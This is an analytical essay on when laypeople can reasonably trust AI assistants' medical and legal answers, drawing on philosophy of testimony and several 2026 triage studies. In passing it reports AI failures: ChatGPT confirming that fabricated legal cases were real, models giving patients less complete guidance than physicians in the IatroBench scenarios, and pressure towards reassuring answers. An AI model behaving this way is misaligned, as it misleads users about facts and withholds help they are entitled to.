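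The woman does badly on all three. She can't answer objections about how the assistant works. She may have used it successfully for months for recipes and emails, but she has no record of how it does on sudden headaches. The assistant also has no causal link to her condition like the one the fuel gauge has to the fuel. What is happening in her head affects the answer only through the words she types, so if she forgets to mention how fast the pain came on, the assistant can't detect it. A home blood pressure monitor would at least measure her. On the instrument view, then, she isn't entitled to believe the answer by default, and needs a record to go on, her own or someone else's.

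Goldberg's later work, *Epistemically engineered environments*, makes that less demanding. It argues that people who rely on instruments also depend on social practices, including what they are entitled to expect of the designers and makers. Someone who buys a thermometer in a pharmacy hasn't tested it, but if they are familiar with the practice of making and selling such things, they can reasonably infer that the makers probably followed its norms. On this view, if an instrument fails because its makers did not do what users were entitled to expect, the makers are at fault for letting the user down. Goldberg thinks such a failure can even defeat the user's justification, though the user may have no way of noticing it.

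It is unclear what users are entitled to expect of an AI assistant. A company may sell it for everything from writing poems to assessing symptoms, while telling users that it is no substitute for a doctor. If users are entitled to expect it to recognise a medical emergency, the company is at fault when it fails to. But if the warning was clear and the user understood it, some of the fault may be theirs.

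Freiman has a different objection to the instrument view. Accounts of instruments deal with signs such as a green light on a charger, and cover whether the light works and whether the user saw it correctly. An assistant's answer is made of sentences, and someone has to assess their content. Freiman describes the older accounts fairly, but the objection doesn't seem to defeat the instrument view, because a tester can record how often an assistant's sentences are true. The practical difficulty is that an assistant, unlike a thermometer, gives thousands of kinds of reading, so its record on one kind of question may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Mallory's (2025) *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices* names a second difficulty in its title. "Stochastic" means partly random, and an assistant can give different answers to the same question on different occasions.

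Of these positions, the instrument view leads to the most useful advice for the woman, which is to ask for a record. Bell's imaginary stranger is a good reminder of what to ask about.

### Whether reliability is enough

A track record matters because it is evidence of reliability, and some philosophers think reliability is all that a trustworthy AI source needs. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) hold that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding or intending anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. But they also want trustworthy systems to be open to refutation and to behave in epistemically virtuous ways. They all work at Google, which sells such systems.

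Andrea Ferrario applies the same idea to the user. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026), Ferrario holds that a user's confidence in a system is justified when it comes from a reliable way of assessing systems, one that tends to judge their trustworthiness correctly. Consulting a sound independent test could be such a method, but going by how caring the answer sounds probably isn't.

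The hardest problem for both versions is deciding which kind of question to measure reliability on. Suppose people ask an assistant 1,000 questions about headaches, ten of which describe emergencies, and it answers 980 correctly, so its reliability is 98%. The 20 errors could include five of the ten emergencies, in which case its reliability for people like the woman is only 50%. She needs the second figure, but to know that it applies to her, she would have to know that a sudden headache belongs in a different group from an ordinary one.

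Another dispute is whether opacity matters once someone has shown that a system is reliable. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, writing about medical AI, argue that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow if they have good evidence that it is reliable. Medicine has precedents, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works.

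*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the other side, arguing that although chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards, they fail internalist ones, which require access to the reasons for a belief. It defends the internalist standard as the one people rely on when they pass on knowledge. That may be the right standard for knowledge, but it is too demanding for someone deciding whether to go to hospital. If Hardwig is right, a patient can rationally rely on a doctor whose reasons she could not follow.

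A better reason to care about opacity is that testers who can see how a system reaches its answers have a better chance of predicting where it will be unreliable. Aspirin tablets are nearly identical, so trials on some of them are good evidence about the rest. An assistant produces a new answer to each new question, and the company can change the model between the test and the evening when the woman uses it. Opacity therefore matters more for unusual questions than for those close to the ones tested. It is mostly a problem for testers and regulators, since the woman could not use the model's inner workings even if the company published them.

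### Whether the assistant does its job

According to Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's account, as Karnatak and colleagues summarise it, an AI is trustworthy if it has a sufficiently strong disposition to fulfil the obligations that its function sets. A smoke alarm should sound when there is smoke, so one that does so dependably is trustworthy even though it has no intentions. Similarly, if part of the assistant's function is to help people with symptoms, it ought to recognise emergencies, which makes the wrong answer about the headache a failure of the assistant and not merely bad luck.

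Unlike a smoke alarm, a general assistant has no single obvious function. The woman uses it to find out whether she is in danger. The company may want it to keep her subscribing, and post-training adjusts it partly towards answers that human raters like. If those pressures determine its function, an assistant could fulfil its obligations by reassuring her. Defenders' best reply is probably that its function should depend on what users may legitimately expect. Someone must then first settle what those expectations are, a question that Goldberg's account also leaves open.

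### Three conditions on the relation between user and answer

Karnatak and colleagues think accuracy is necessary, but these accounts leave out the relation between a particular user and a particular output. They define a trustworthy system as one that gives a user, in their actual situation, adequate grounds to rely on an output, verify it, contest it or hold back. They derive three conditions from philosophical work on trustworthy testimony, without assuming that an AI believes or knows anything.

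**Epistemic humility** means showing the limits of the system's competence in a way the user can act on. The system should tell the woman that a description can't rule out a bleed and that she should call an ambulance now. A line at the bottom of the screen advising her that AI can make mistakes would not be enough. The system also has to maintain the warning throughout the conversation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether its invented cases were real, and it confirmed that they were. If the woman replied that she often gets migraines and this must be another, a humble system would not drop its warning just because she wanted it to agree.

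**Epistemic access** means the user can inspect the basis of an answer and contest it. A citation does not provide this access if the user can't tell whether the source supports the claim or why the system chose it.

**Resistance to epistemic injustice** means taking users' knowledge and need for guidance seriously. Karnatak and colleagues discuss IatroBench, a medical benchmark that presented the same clinical facts in 22 scenarios, once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. The scenarios involved people who could not get ordinary care or had already tried to. Across five models, the physician versions got more complete guidance. For example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional. An automated judge found no harm in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated harmful,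 so a test scored by such a judge could count an unhelpful refusal as safe.

Each condition has a threshold that depends on the stakes, and doing well on one cannot make up for falling short on another. For example, more detailed citations would not help a user whom the system had reassured with false confidence. Karnatak and colleagues therefore oppose adding the results into a single trust score, which could hide a serious failure.

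Meeting their conditions can also make an assistant less useful. AVA-AI, an assistant for development professionals that Karnatak helped to study, declined to answer 40–70% of the time when it had only about 50 reports, and users took the refusals to mean it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, refusals fell below 10%, and users could read them as a judgement about the evidence. Someone who has seen an assistant recommend a doctor for every minor complaint may likewise ignore that advice when it matters.

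The access condition is the hardest to defend for lay users. Karnatak and colleagues write mainly about professionals, who can often judge a source once they see it. The woman could open a neurology paper and learn nothing from it. If her reliance is warranted only when she can assess the evidence herself, she would almost never be justified in relying on a medical answer or a doctor. Karnatak and colleagues could set a lower threshold for her, but they offer no method for setting thresholds and say their framework is not a scoring system.

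The rule against compensation also seems too strict for an individual decision. An assistant might give no sources and no way to contest its answers, but catch nearly every emergency in many careful tests. If it told the woman to go to hospital and she knew about the tests, she would have excellent grounds for going, even though the missing sources would be a good reason to criticise the company.

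The three conditions are therefore more convincing as demands on companies than as a test of whether one user's reliance is warranted. Other people can also do some of the inspecting for the user. Patients rely on drugs whose trial data they could not interpret, because regulators and independent researchers have examined the data and can object in public. A user could have similar grounds for relying on an AI assistant if independent testers have examined how it performs on questions like hers.

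## Reading test results for one's own case

A user who looks for an assistant's record will find many scores, some above 90%. Each is an average over particular questions, asked by particular people in a particular form. The question from the woman with the sudden headache belongs to many groups at once, including health questions, questions about headaches, questions about headaches that peaked within a minute, and questions typed in a hurry by someone in pain. Choosing which group's score to use is called the reference-class problem.

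No test score exists for the user's case alone, so the usual advice is to use the score for the narrowest group that fits it and still has enough cases. A narrower group is more like the user's situation, but its score is less certain because it rests on fewer cases.

Two studies published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 show how much the choice matters. One changed who asked the questions. The other reported an alarming failure rate for emergencies, and researchers have since disagreed about which emergencies and what kind of question the rate applies to.

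### The same models with and without users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared large language models (LLMs) working alone with members of the public using the same models. Three doctors wrote ten cases, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The three agreed on the right level of care for each case, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions each case might involve.

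The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone imagined having the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group produced 600 responses.

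| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

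On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that a doctor would want to rule out.

The four groups did about equally well at choosing care. Overall, people chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. The woman needs to know where to go more than she needs a diagnosis, and even the models alone averaged only 56.3% at choosing where to go. The claim that AI gets 95% of cases right is based on a different task, which the models did without a user.

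### Where the conversations broke down

The table shows two separate losses. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full case, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Of the people whose model had mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half included one in their final answer.

Much of the first loss came from what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the first message in 16 of them gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes a user whose case involved gallstones. The user didn't say where the stomach pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

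Two people with the cinema case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the pain came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a good reason for more alarm, but a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, so the first answer was dangerous even without it.

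The second loss came when users chose among a model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were right. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed pretty confident. Another held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions, a clever check but a risky one in an emergency.

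Developers often use cheaper tests in place of tests with real people, but these did not predict the failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real people. Their success at naming conditions in a given case was unrelated to real people's success in that case.

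The study has two main limits. The cases were invented, and the participants were paid £2.25 and were not in pain. A person with a real headache knows how fast it started without having to find that in a page of text, but she may be too frightened to describe it well. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The second limit is that all ten cases were common conditions, so results might differ for rare ones.

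Second, the models tested are old, as Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. According to CNA Lifestyle, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had phased out the model in the study. The spokesperson also said that current models are much better at health questions and roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, but these claims rest on OpenAI's own data. More follow-up questions should reduce the first loss, but they help less when a user hears the right suggestion among wrong ones and picks a wrong one. The gap between how well models do alone and how well they do with users may well be smaller in late 2026. Until someone measures it again, a user who sees a score for a model tested alone should expect to do worse than that score.

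### Half of which emergencies?

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. The team, based at Mount Sinai in New York, ran its main test from 9 to 11 January. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, and the test used four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and go to the emergency department now.

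The team wrote 30 short cases, each in two versions, one with measurements such as vital signs and lab results and one without. For each of these 60 vignettes, they varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message contained a comment that might sway the answer, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 16 variants of each vignette and 960 responses in total.

ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies, a finding that made headlines. It also sent many people to a doctor unnecessarily, and recognised only 35% of the cases that patients could safely monitor at home. It did best on cases of intermediate urgency.

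The 52% failure rate represents 33 of 64 responses. All 64 concern only two diagnoses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. In several of these answers, ChatGPT Health described the attack as needing prompt attention but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign.

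After a reviewer objected that the study included so few emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets lowers the failure rate from 52% to 17%. Both figures depend on how many hard and easy cases the researchers chose to include, so neither is the failure rate for emergencies in general.

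The large number of responses doesn't solve this because, as the same reviewer pointed out in the published peer review, they don't amount to 960 separate tests if most of the variations don't affect the tool's answers. Counting diagnoses is more realistic, but it leaves little evidence either for or against the tool. A tool that failed on half of all emergency diagnoses would still pass four in a row about one time in sixteen.

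The comments that might sway the answer included reports of someone playing the symptoms down. They made no significant difference in clear-cut cases. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels, they raised the share of answers that shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 shifts with or without such a comment, 21 were towards less urgent care, so the effect on safety is less clear than the effect on consistency. Only about three of the 480 borderline answers fell below the range the doctors accepted, which means that most of the shifts towards less urgent care stayed within it. Still, if the woman's husband thinks she is making a fuss, she has little to gain by telling the assistant. (The patient's race and gender made no significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule one out.)

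ChatGPT Health's responses also depended on whether the message included measurements. When a case was safe to monitor at home, it got it right 65.6% of the time with measurements and 4.7% without them. In one case involving suicidal thoughts, a banner pointing to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no lab results and in none when it did. People at home usually have no lab results, so an average over both versions doesn't represent the performance any particular user would get.

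OpenAI objected that people use ChatGPT Health in conversation, where it can ask for more information, and not for a verdict on a single message. It added that only a limited number of users had access at the time, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). Pulse reports that the company also said it continually updates the model. The test prompt did forbid follow-up questions, instructing the tool to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask something first.

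Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that their test was, if anything, too easy, because its vignettes were complete and well organised and real messages often aren't. The users in Bean's study left out important symptoms, which supports this argument. But a tool that can ask questions may recover some of what a user leaves out, and neither side had tested which effect is larger.

### Changing the form of the question

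In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the 52% came from the test itself. In their first study, they wrote 17 new cases and gave them to five newer models, both in the exam-style format and as ordinary patient messages. The models did somewhat better with ordinary messages (70.1%) than with the exam-style format (63.6%).

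In one asthma case, when asked to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they answered in their own words. Two Claude models got it right every time in both formats. The first version of the paper reported only this study and concluded that the test format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

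A second study complicated the findings. The researchers tested six models in four formats on the 60 original vignettes, using the version without swaying comments or obstacles to care.

| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Answers the original doctors would accept | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
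| Patient's own style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did worst when both the question and the answer were in ordinary prose, which is how people use them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their general claim that models triage better in natural conversation.

They give a good reason not to take the 50% at face value. The scorers had classified every failed answer as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The four-level scale has no category for same-day care. About 60% of prose answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, so a test that stops after one message scores an unfinished consultation.

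The doctors also disagree about the right answer. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send the asthma patient to the emergency room, and the three doctors who set his study's standard agreed closely with one another. The doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought that seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours was defensible for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If that is right, some of the 52% isn't error. But this is the opinion of one doctor, who co-wrote the paper, and the original team cited asthma guidelines for its view.

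The replication has other weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge:

- They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. On the four emergency vignettes in the version they used, the original data show it failing on one. That is 25%, but of only four answers.
- Language models wrote the 17 cases in the first study, under a doctor's direction, and also scored the prose answers. In the second study, the two scoring models disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to questions in the patient's style.
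- Each format produced fresh answers. A model may have given different advice when it had to pick a letter, so the study can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scorers read it.
- None of the formats allowed a second message, though OpenAI's objection was about exactly that.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency, but the replication does not show that the real rate is low. Results for the asthma case without measurements were poor in every format, including the two that asked for a letter.

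### Which errors the score counts

An assistant can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separated them in the same set of cases. The researchers asked models how likely it was that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. They could then tell whether a model failed to recognise emergencies or recognised them but didn't readily advise going to hospital.

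ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of other cases. The newer models tested caught 94–100%, with false alarms in 12–28%, but these results cover only asthma and ketoacidosis.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people with some symptom need emergency care, a figure invented for this example. A tool that catches 48% of emergencies and raises false alarms in 10% of other cases gives the right advice to 858 people. A tool that catches 95% of emergencies and raises false alarms in 20% of other cases gives the right advice to 815. The first tool is more accurate overall, but it misses 52 emergencies, while the second misses 5. The woman would also have more reason to trust the second tool if it told her to stay at home. Of the 862 people who get that advice from the first tool, 52 need emergency care, or about 6%. With the second tool, it is 5 of 725, or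 about 0.7%.

Both percentages depend on the invented figure of 100 in 1,000. If emergencies are more common among people with her kind of headache than among headache sufferers in general, a reassuring answer is less reliable for her than for them. The choice of reference class therefore affects the estimates of both how often the tool catches emergencies in people like her and how common those emergencies are.

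How readily a tool should send people to hospital depends on how bad each error is. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, a patient should go whenever the chance of an emergency is above one in eleven. Yamin and colleagues found that most models' advice shifted in the right direction when the prompt stated such a ratio. With ratios of five or ten, GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies without more false alarms. They infer that much of the original failure, but not all of it, came from an unstated threshold for sending people to hospital that was too high. They could not test this explanation on ChatGPT Health itself because its January version is no longer publicly available.

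### Tests with real patients

The studies so far used invented cases. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI triage tools on records of 10,030 real emergency-department visits. The better tool, a language model with a triage prompt, matched the urgency level in the record 57.5% of the time. Counting answers one level too urgent as correct raises its score to 86.1%. It assigned too low an urgency level to 13.1% of patients overall, 26.3% of those with acute neurological complaints, and 67.1% of the most urgent patients. The other tool, which added fixed rules to the language model, did worse on all of these measures.

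The 67.1% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all of the errors were by a single level on a five-level scale. Such an error may mean a longer wait for someone already in an emergency department, but the woman is deciding whether to go at all, and an error could keep her at home. Real records are better than invented cases, but these cover only people who had already decided to go in. They leave out everyone who stayed at home, including people who should have gone.

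Cotte and colleagues found a more favourable result in their study of an AI symptom-assessment platform, which looked at what patients intended to do and what care they actually sought. According to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, patients were less uncertain after using the platform and made more appropriate use of care. This is closer to what a user wants to know than any score on vignettes, because the study followed people through to a decision. But the result doesn't necessarily apply to a general assistant, because a platform built to assess symptoms may do much of the questioning itself, and Bean's users had trouble with that step. A better average also doesn't rule out missed emergencies. Heerschap and colleagues cite earlier evaluations of symptom checkers in which the advice on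 urgency matched the accepted answer in 63% of cases.

### A checklist for reading a score

This list is for users who, unlike the woman, have time to look, and for anyone judging afterwards whether a user's trust was reasonable.

1. **Who asked the questions?** The most useful test has lay users asking about their own problems, and the next best has lay users with invented ones. A score for a model working alone leaves out everything that goes wrong between model and user. A professional may also get fuller answers than a patient with the same problem, as IatroBench found.

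2. **What form did the questions and answers take?** A user should check whether the test allowed follow-up questions, whether it supplied information that they don't have, and whether it included anything like their own question. The tenant, for example, would learn little about his filing deadline from a model's score on a bar exam.

3. **Which version did the researchers test, and when?** The company may have changed the model since. Old results are better evidence of how people misuse an assistant than of what the current model knows.

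4. **Which errors does the score count, and in how many separate cases?** For a possible emergency, the important figure is the share of emergencies that the tool missed. The number of different problems in the test matters more than the number of responses. For the saver, a wrong figure that changes her decision matters more than ten that don't, and an average treats them alike.

5. **Who paid?** OpenAI's evidence that its newer models are better is its own. Yamin did his research during an internship at Microsoft, which sells AI products, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) advertises the hospital's own medical AI alongside its criticism of OpenAI's. Bean and colleagues had support from Prolific, the company through which they recruited participants, as well as from a foundation and public funders, and declared no competing interests. A financial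 interest doesn't make a result wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether outsiders can check it. Ramaswamy and colleagues released their cases and ChatGPT Health's answers, which is how other researchers could find out what the 52% was made of.

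## Judging an answer by the signs a layperson can see

A user who finds no relevant test, or has no time to look for one, can still judge by the answer itself. Laypeople often have little more to go on when they judge a human expert. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can have good reason to believe one of two experts who contradict each other. Suppose one housing lawyer tells the tenant that his eviction notice is valid and another tells him it isn't. He has to decide which lawyer to believe before the deadline, without legal training.

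### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig counts people as experts if they have done the inquiry, even if their conclusions are wrong. Goldman requires an expert to have many more true beliefs about a field than most people, and the skill to answer new questions in it. Goldman's definition suits the tenant better because he wants the right answer, but he can't see directly which lawyer meets it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the tenant could use: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, how others rate them (including their credentials), what interests they have in the question, and how often they have been right before.

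The tenant can't do much with the arguments, because many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But the tenant might notice that one lawyer answers every point the other makes and gets no answers to her own, and the best explanation may be that she knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness gives those too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it.

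An AI assistant usually has no opponent to challenge its answer. A tenant in a dispute can ask it to argue the landlord's side as well, but the same model then writes both arguments, so the stronger one isn't evidence that its author knows more. The assistant also replies quickly and smoothly whatever the question, so speed and fluency aren't evidence of knowledge either.

Goldman holds that agreement among experts counts only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. This requirement is a particular problem for anyone who checks a chatbot's answer by asking a second one.

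Credentials are much weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor. A medical licence is good evidence about a doctor partly because the people who pass the exam have usually also spent years with patients. A model can pass the exam without that experience. In Bean's study, a model's high exam scores did not guarantee that people using it would do well.

A layperson can still consider the interests behind an answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. Users can often find out who makes an assistant and how the company earns money. This helps less in choosing between assistants if their makers all have similar interests.

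Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a tenant who can't tell right answers from wrong ones in housing law can still sometimes count a lawyer's past successes, because a statement that only experts can check at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. Only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street will know on the day. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can see that the car runs again after the mechanic's repair. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck, since there were many things the mechanic could have tried.

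This works for AI assistants too, but users with medical, legal or financial questions often learn the outcome late or never, so they depend on records that testers have compiled. Goldman also thinks novices can extend their trust in proven experts to the people those experts trained. That inference is much weaker for a language model. Experts wrote some of its training text, but so did people on question-and-answer forums and social media, and the company did not need any expert's approval to release the model.

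### Why the usual strategies fail with chatbots

P. D. Magnus is more pessimistic than Goldman. In *On trusting chatbots*, he argues that five strategies people use to judge online claims all fail when the source is a chatbot.

One way to judge an answer is by the authority of its source. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot have authority, because it has a model of discourse and no independent connection to the world. He compares it to a chess program trained on everything people have written about chess, which might play well for a while and then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. He considers an objection from researchers who trained a model on records of the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. He replies that their model was trained only on games, whereas a chatbot's training text mixes Othello games with essays on Shakespeare's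 play.

The reply explains how a chatbot could go wrong, but not how often it does. People rightly rely on thermometers, which have no concern for the truth either. Magnus doubts that a reliability figure would help, because companies keep changing their models, and answers vary with the topic and wording of the question. Those are good reasons to want narrow, recent tests, but not to ignore test results.

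Magnus's argument about style is stronger. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up a field's language while learning its content. He borrows a distinction from Harry Collins and Robert Evans between interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to do its work. The two tend to go together in people, but a language model learns experts' style directly from their text, so its fluency is poor evidence that it has the facts right.

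Users can also judge whether a claim is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", and it told him that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can see that this is wrong, because two of the names don't match. But plausibility only helps to reject answers. A plausible answer may still be a guess, and the model gives no reliable warning when it is guessing.

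People also commonly test a source on things they already know and, if it gets those right, trust it on the rest. (Magnus calls this calibration, a word that elsewhere means the match between confidence and accuracy.) He points out that it would be a coincidence if an ordinary source's knowledge ended exactly where the user's does. But a chatbot's reliability on one topic is little evidence of its reliability on the next. ChatGPT gave him a good account of a general debate but often gave terrible answers about a specific thesis within it.

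The problem may be worse for lay users than Magnus suggests. They tend to know facts that many people have written about, and a model is more likely to get those facts right. The tenant may know that a landlord generally needs a court order to evict him, and the assistant's answer will probably match. But he has read little about how his local court counts days after someone tapes a notice to a door, and the model's training data contains little about it. The model may therefore be more likely to make mistakes on the points the user knows least about.

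The remaining strategy is to compare several sources, which helps little if they are all chatbots. Magnus's example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and a current assistant that searches the web might well handle it better. But writing like an expert still wouldn't show that the assistant has an expert's knowledge. Magnus concludes that people shouldn't trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. Good results on a test of questions like the user's own would be such a reason.

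### Legal advice without the author's name

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, studied how people respond to the text of an answer alone. They took 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real posts on a British legal advice forum, and got one short answer to each from ChatGPT-4o and another from a specialist lawyer. UK residents read nine answers of each kind and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

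| Experiment | People | What they knew or did | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Author hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Author shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | Author hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 3 | 110 | Tried to identify the author | – | – |

When the author was hidden, people were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's, and the result held in the repeat experiment. When the author was shown, there was no significant difference. In the third experiment, people were slightly better than chance at telling the texts apart. Given one text of each kind, they would correctly pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

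The preference for the model's advice is real but small, at a quarter to half a point on a nine-point scale. There is only weak evidence that telling people who wrote the advice changed this preference, as the results were about 1.6 times as likely if the label made a difference as if it didn't. The comparison may have favoured the model, because lawyers rarely give clients a one-paragraph summary and these lawyers worked for free.

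Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether any of the advice was right, so they haven't shown that people prefer worse advice. One of their cases suggests how that could happen. A man's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and explained what the law forbids. The lawyer said the ticket presumably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained that Act instead. The correction is a sign of knowledge, but a layperson could easily mistake it for uncertainty.

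### What a sign is worth

A sign helps only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule, which Goldman uses to work out what a second expert's agreement adds, gives the exact relation:

P(right | sign) / P(wrong | sign) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(sign | right) / P(sign | wrong)]

The left side gives the odds that an answer is right after the user has seen the sign. The first ratio on the right gives the odds before the user sees it. The last ratio measures how much the sign changes those odds, and a value of 1 means they stay the same.

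A sign of quality, however impressive, does little to help a user pick out the right answers if nearly all answers have it. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of an assistant's answers to some kind of question are right, and that 98% of the right answers and 96% of the wrong ones sound confident. The chance that a confident answer is right is then 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.96), or about 50.5%, barely higher than the 50% chance before the user noticed the tone.

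### Confidence

The best-known evidence about tone comes from an audit in the journal *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, ten per topic on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm. According to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

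BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that the chatbots answered with consistent confidence and few caveats, and refused to answer only twice in 250 questions. A user who took a confident tone as a sign of truth would have accepted almost every answer, good or bad.

Tiller and colleagues chose topics already prone to misinformation and designed their questions to push the chatbots towards it, so the audit doesn't show that half of all health answers are bad. They acknowledge that this design may have overstated the problem. The models are also more than a year and a half old. But 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions, which are closer to what the woman with the headache would type than questions with a fixed set of answers.

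Newer assistants did better on a narrower subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. None gave potentially harmful advice. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no inaccurate or misleading statements, but each answered only 11 questions.

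A model's stated confidence could still become a useful sign. Models assign probabilities to their possible answers, and these often carry some information about whether an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared this internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. With ordinary explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were and were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence narrowed both gaps.

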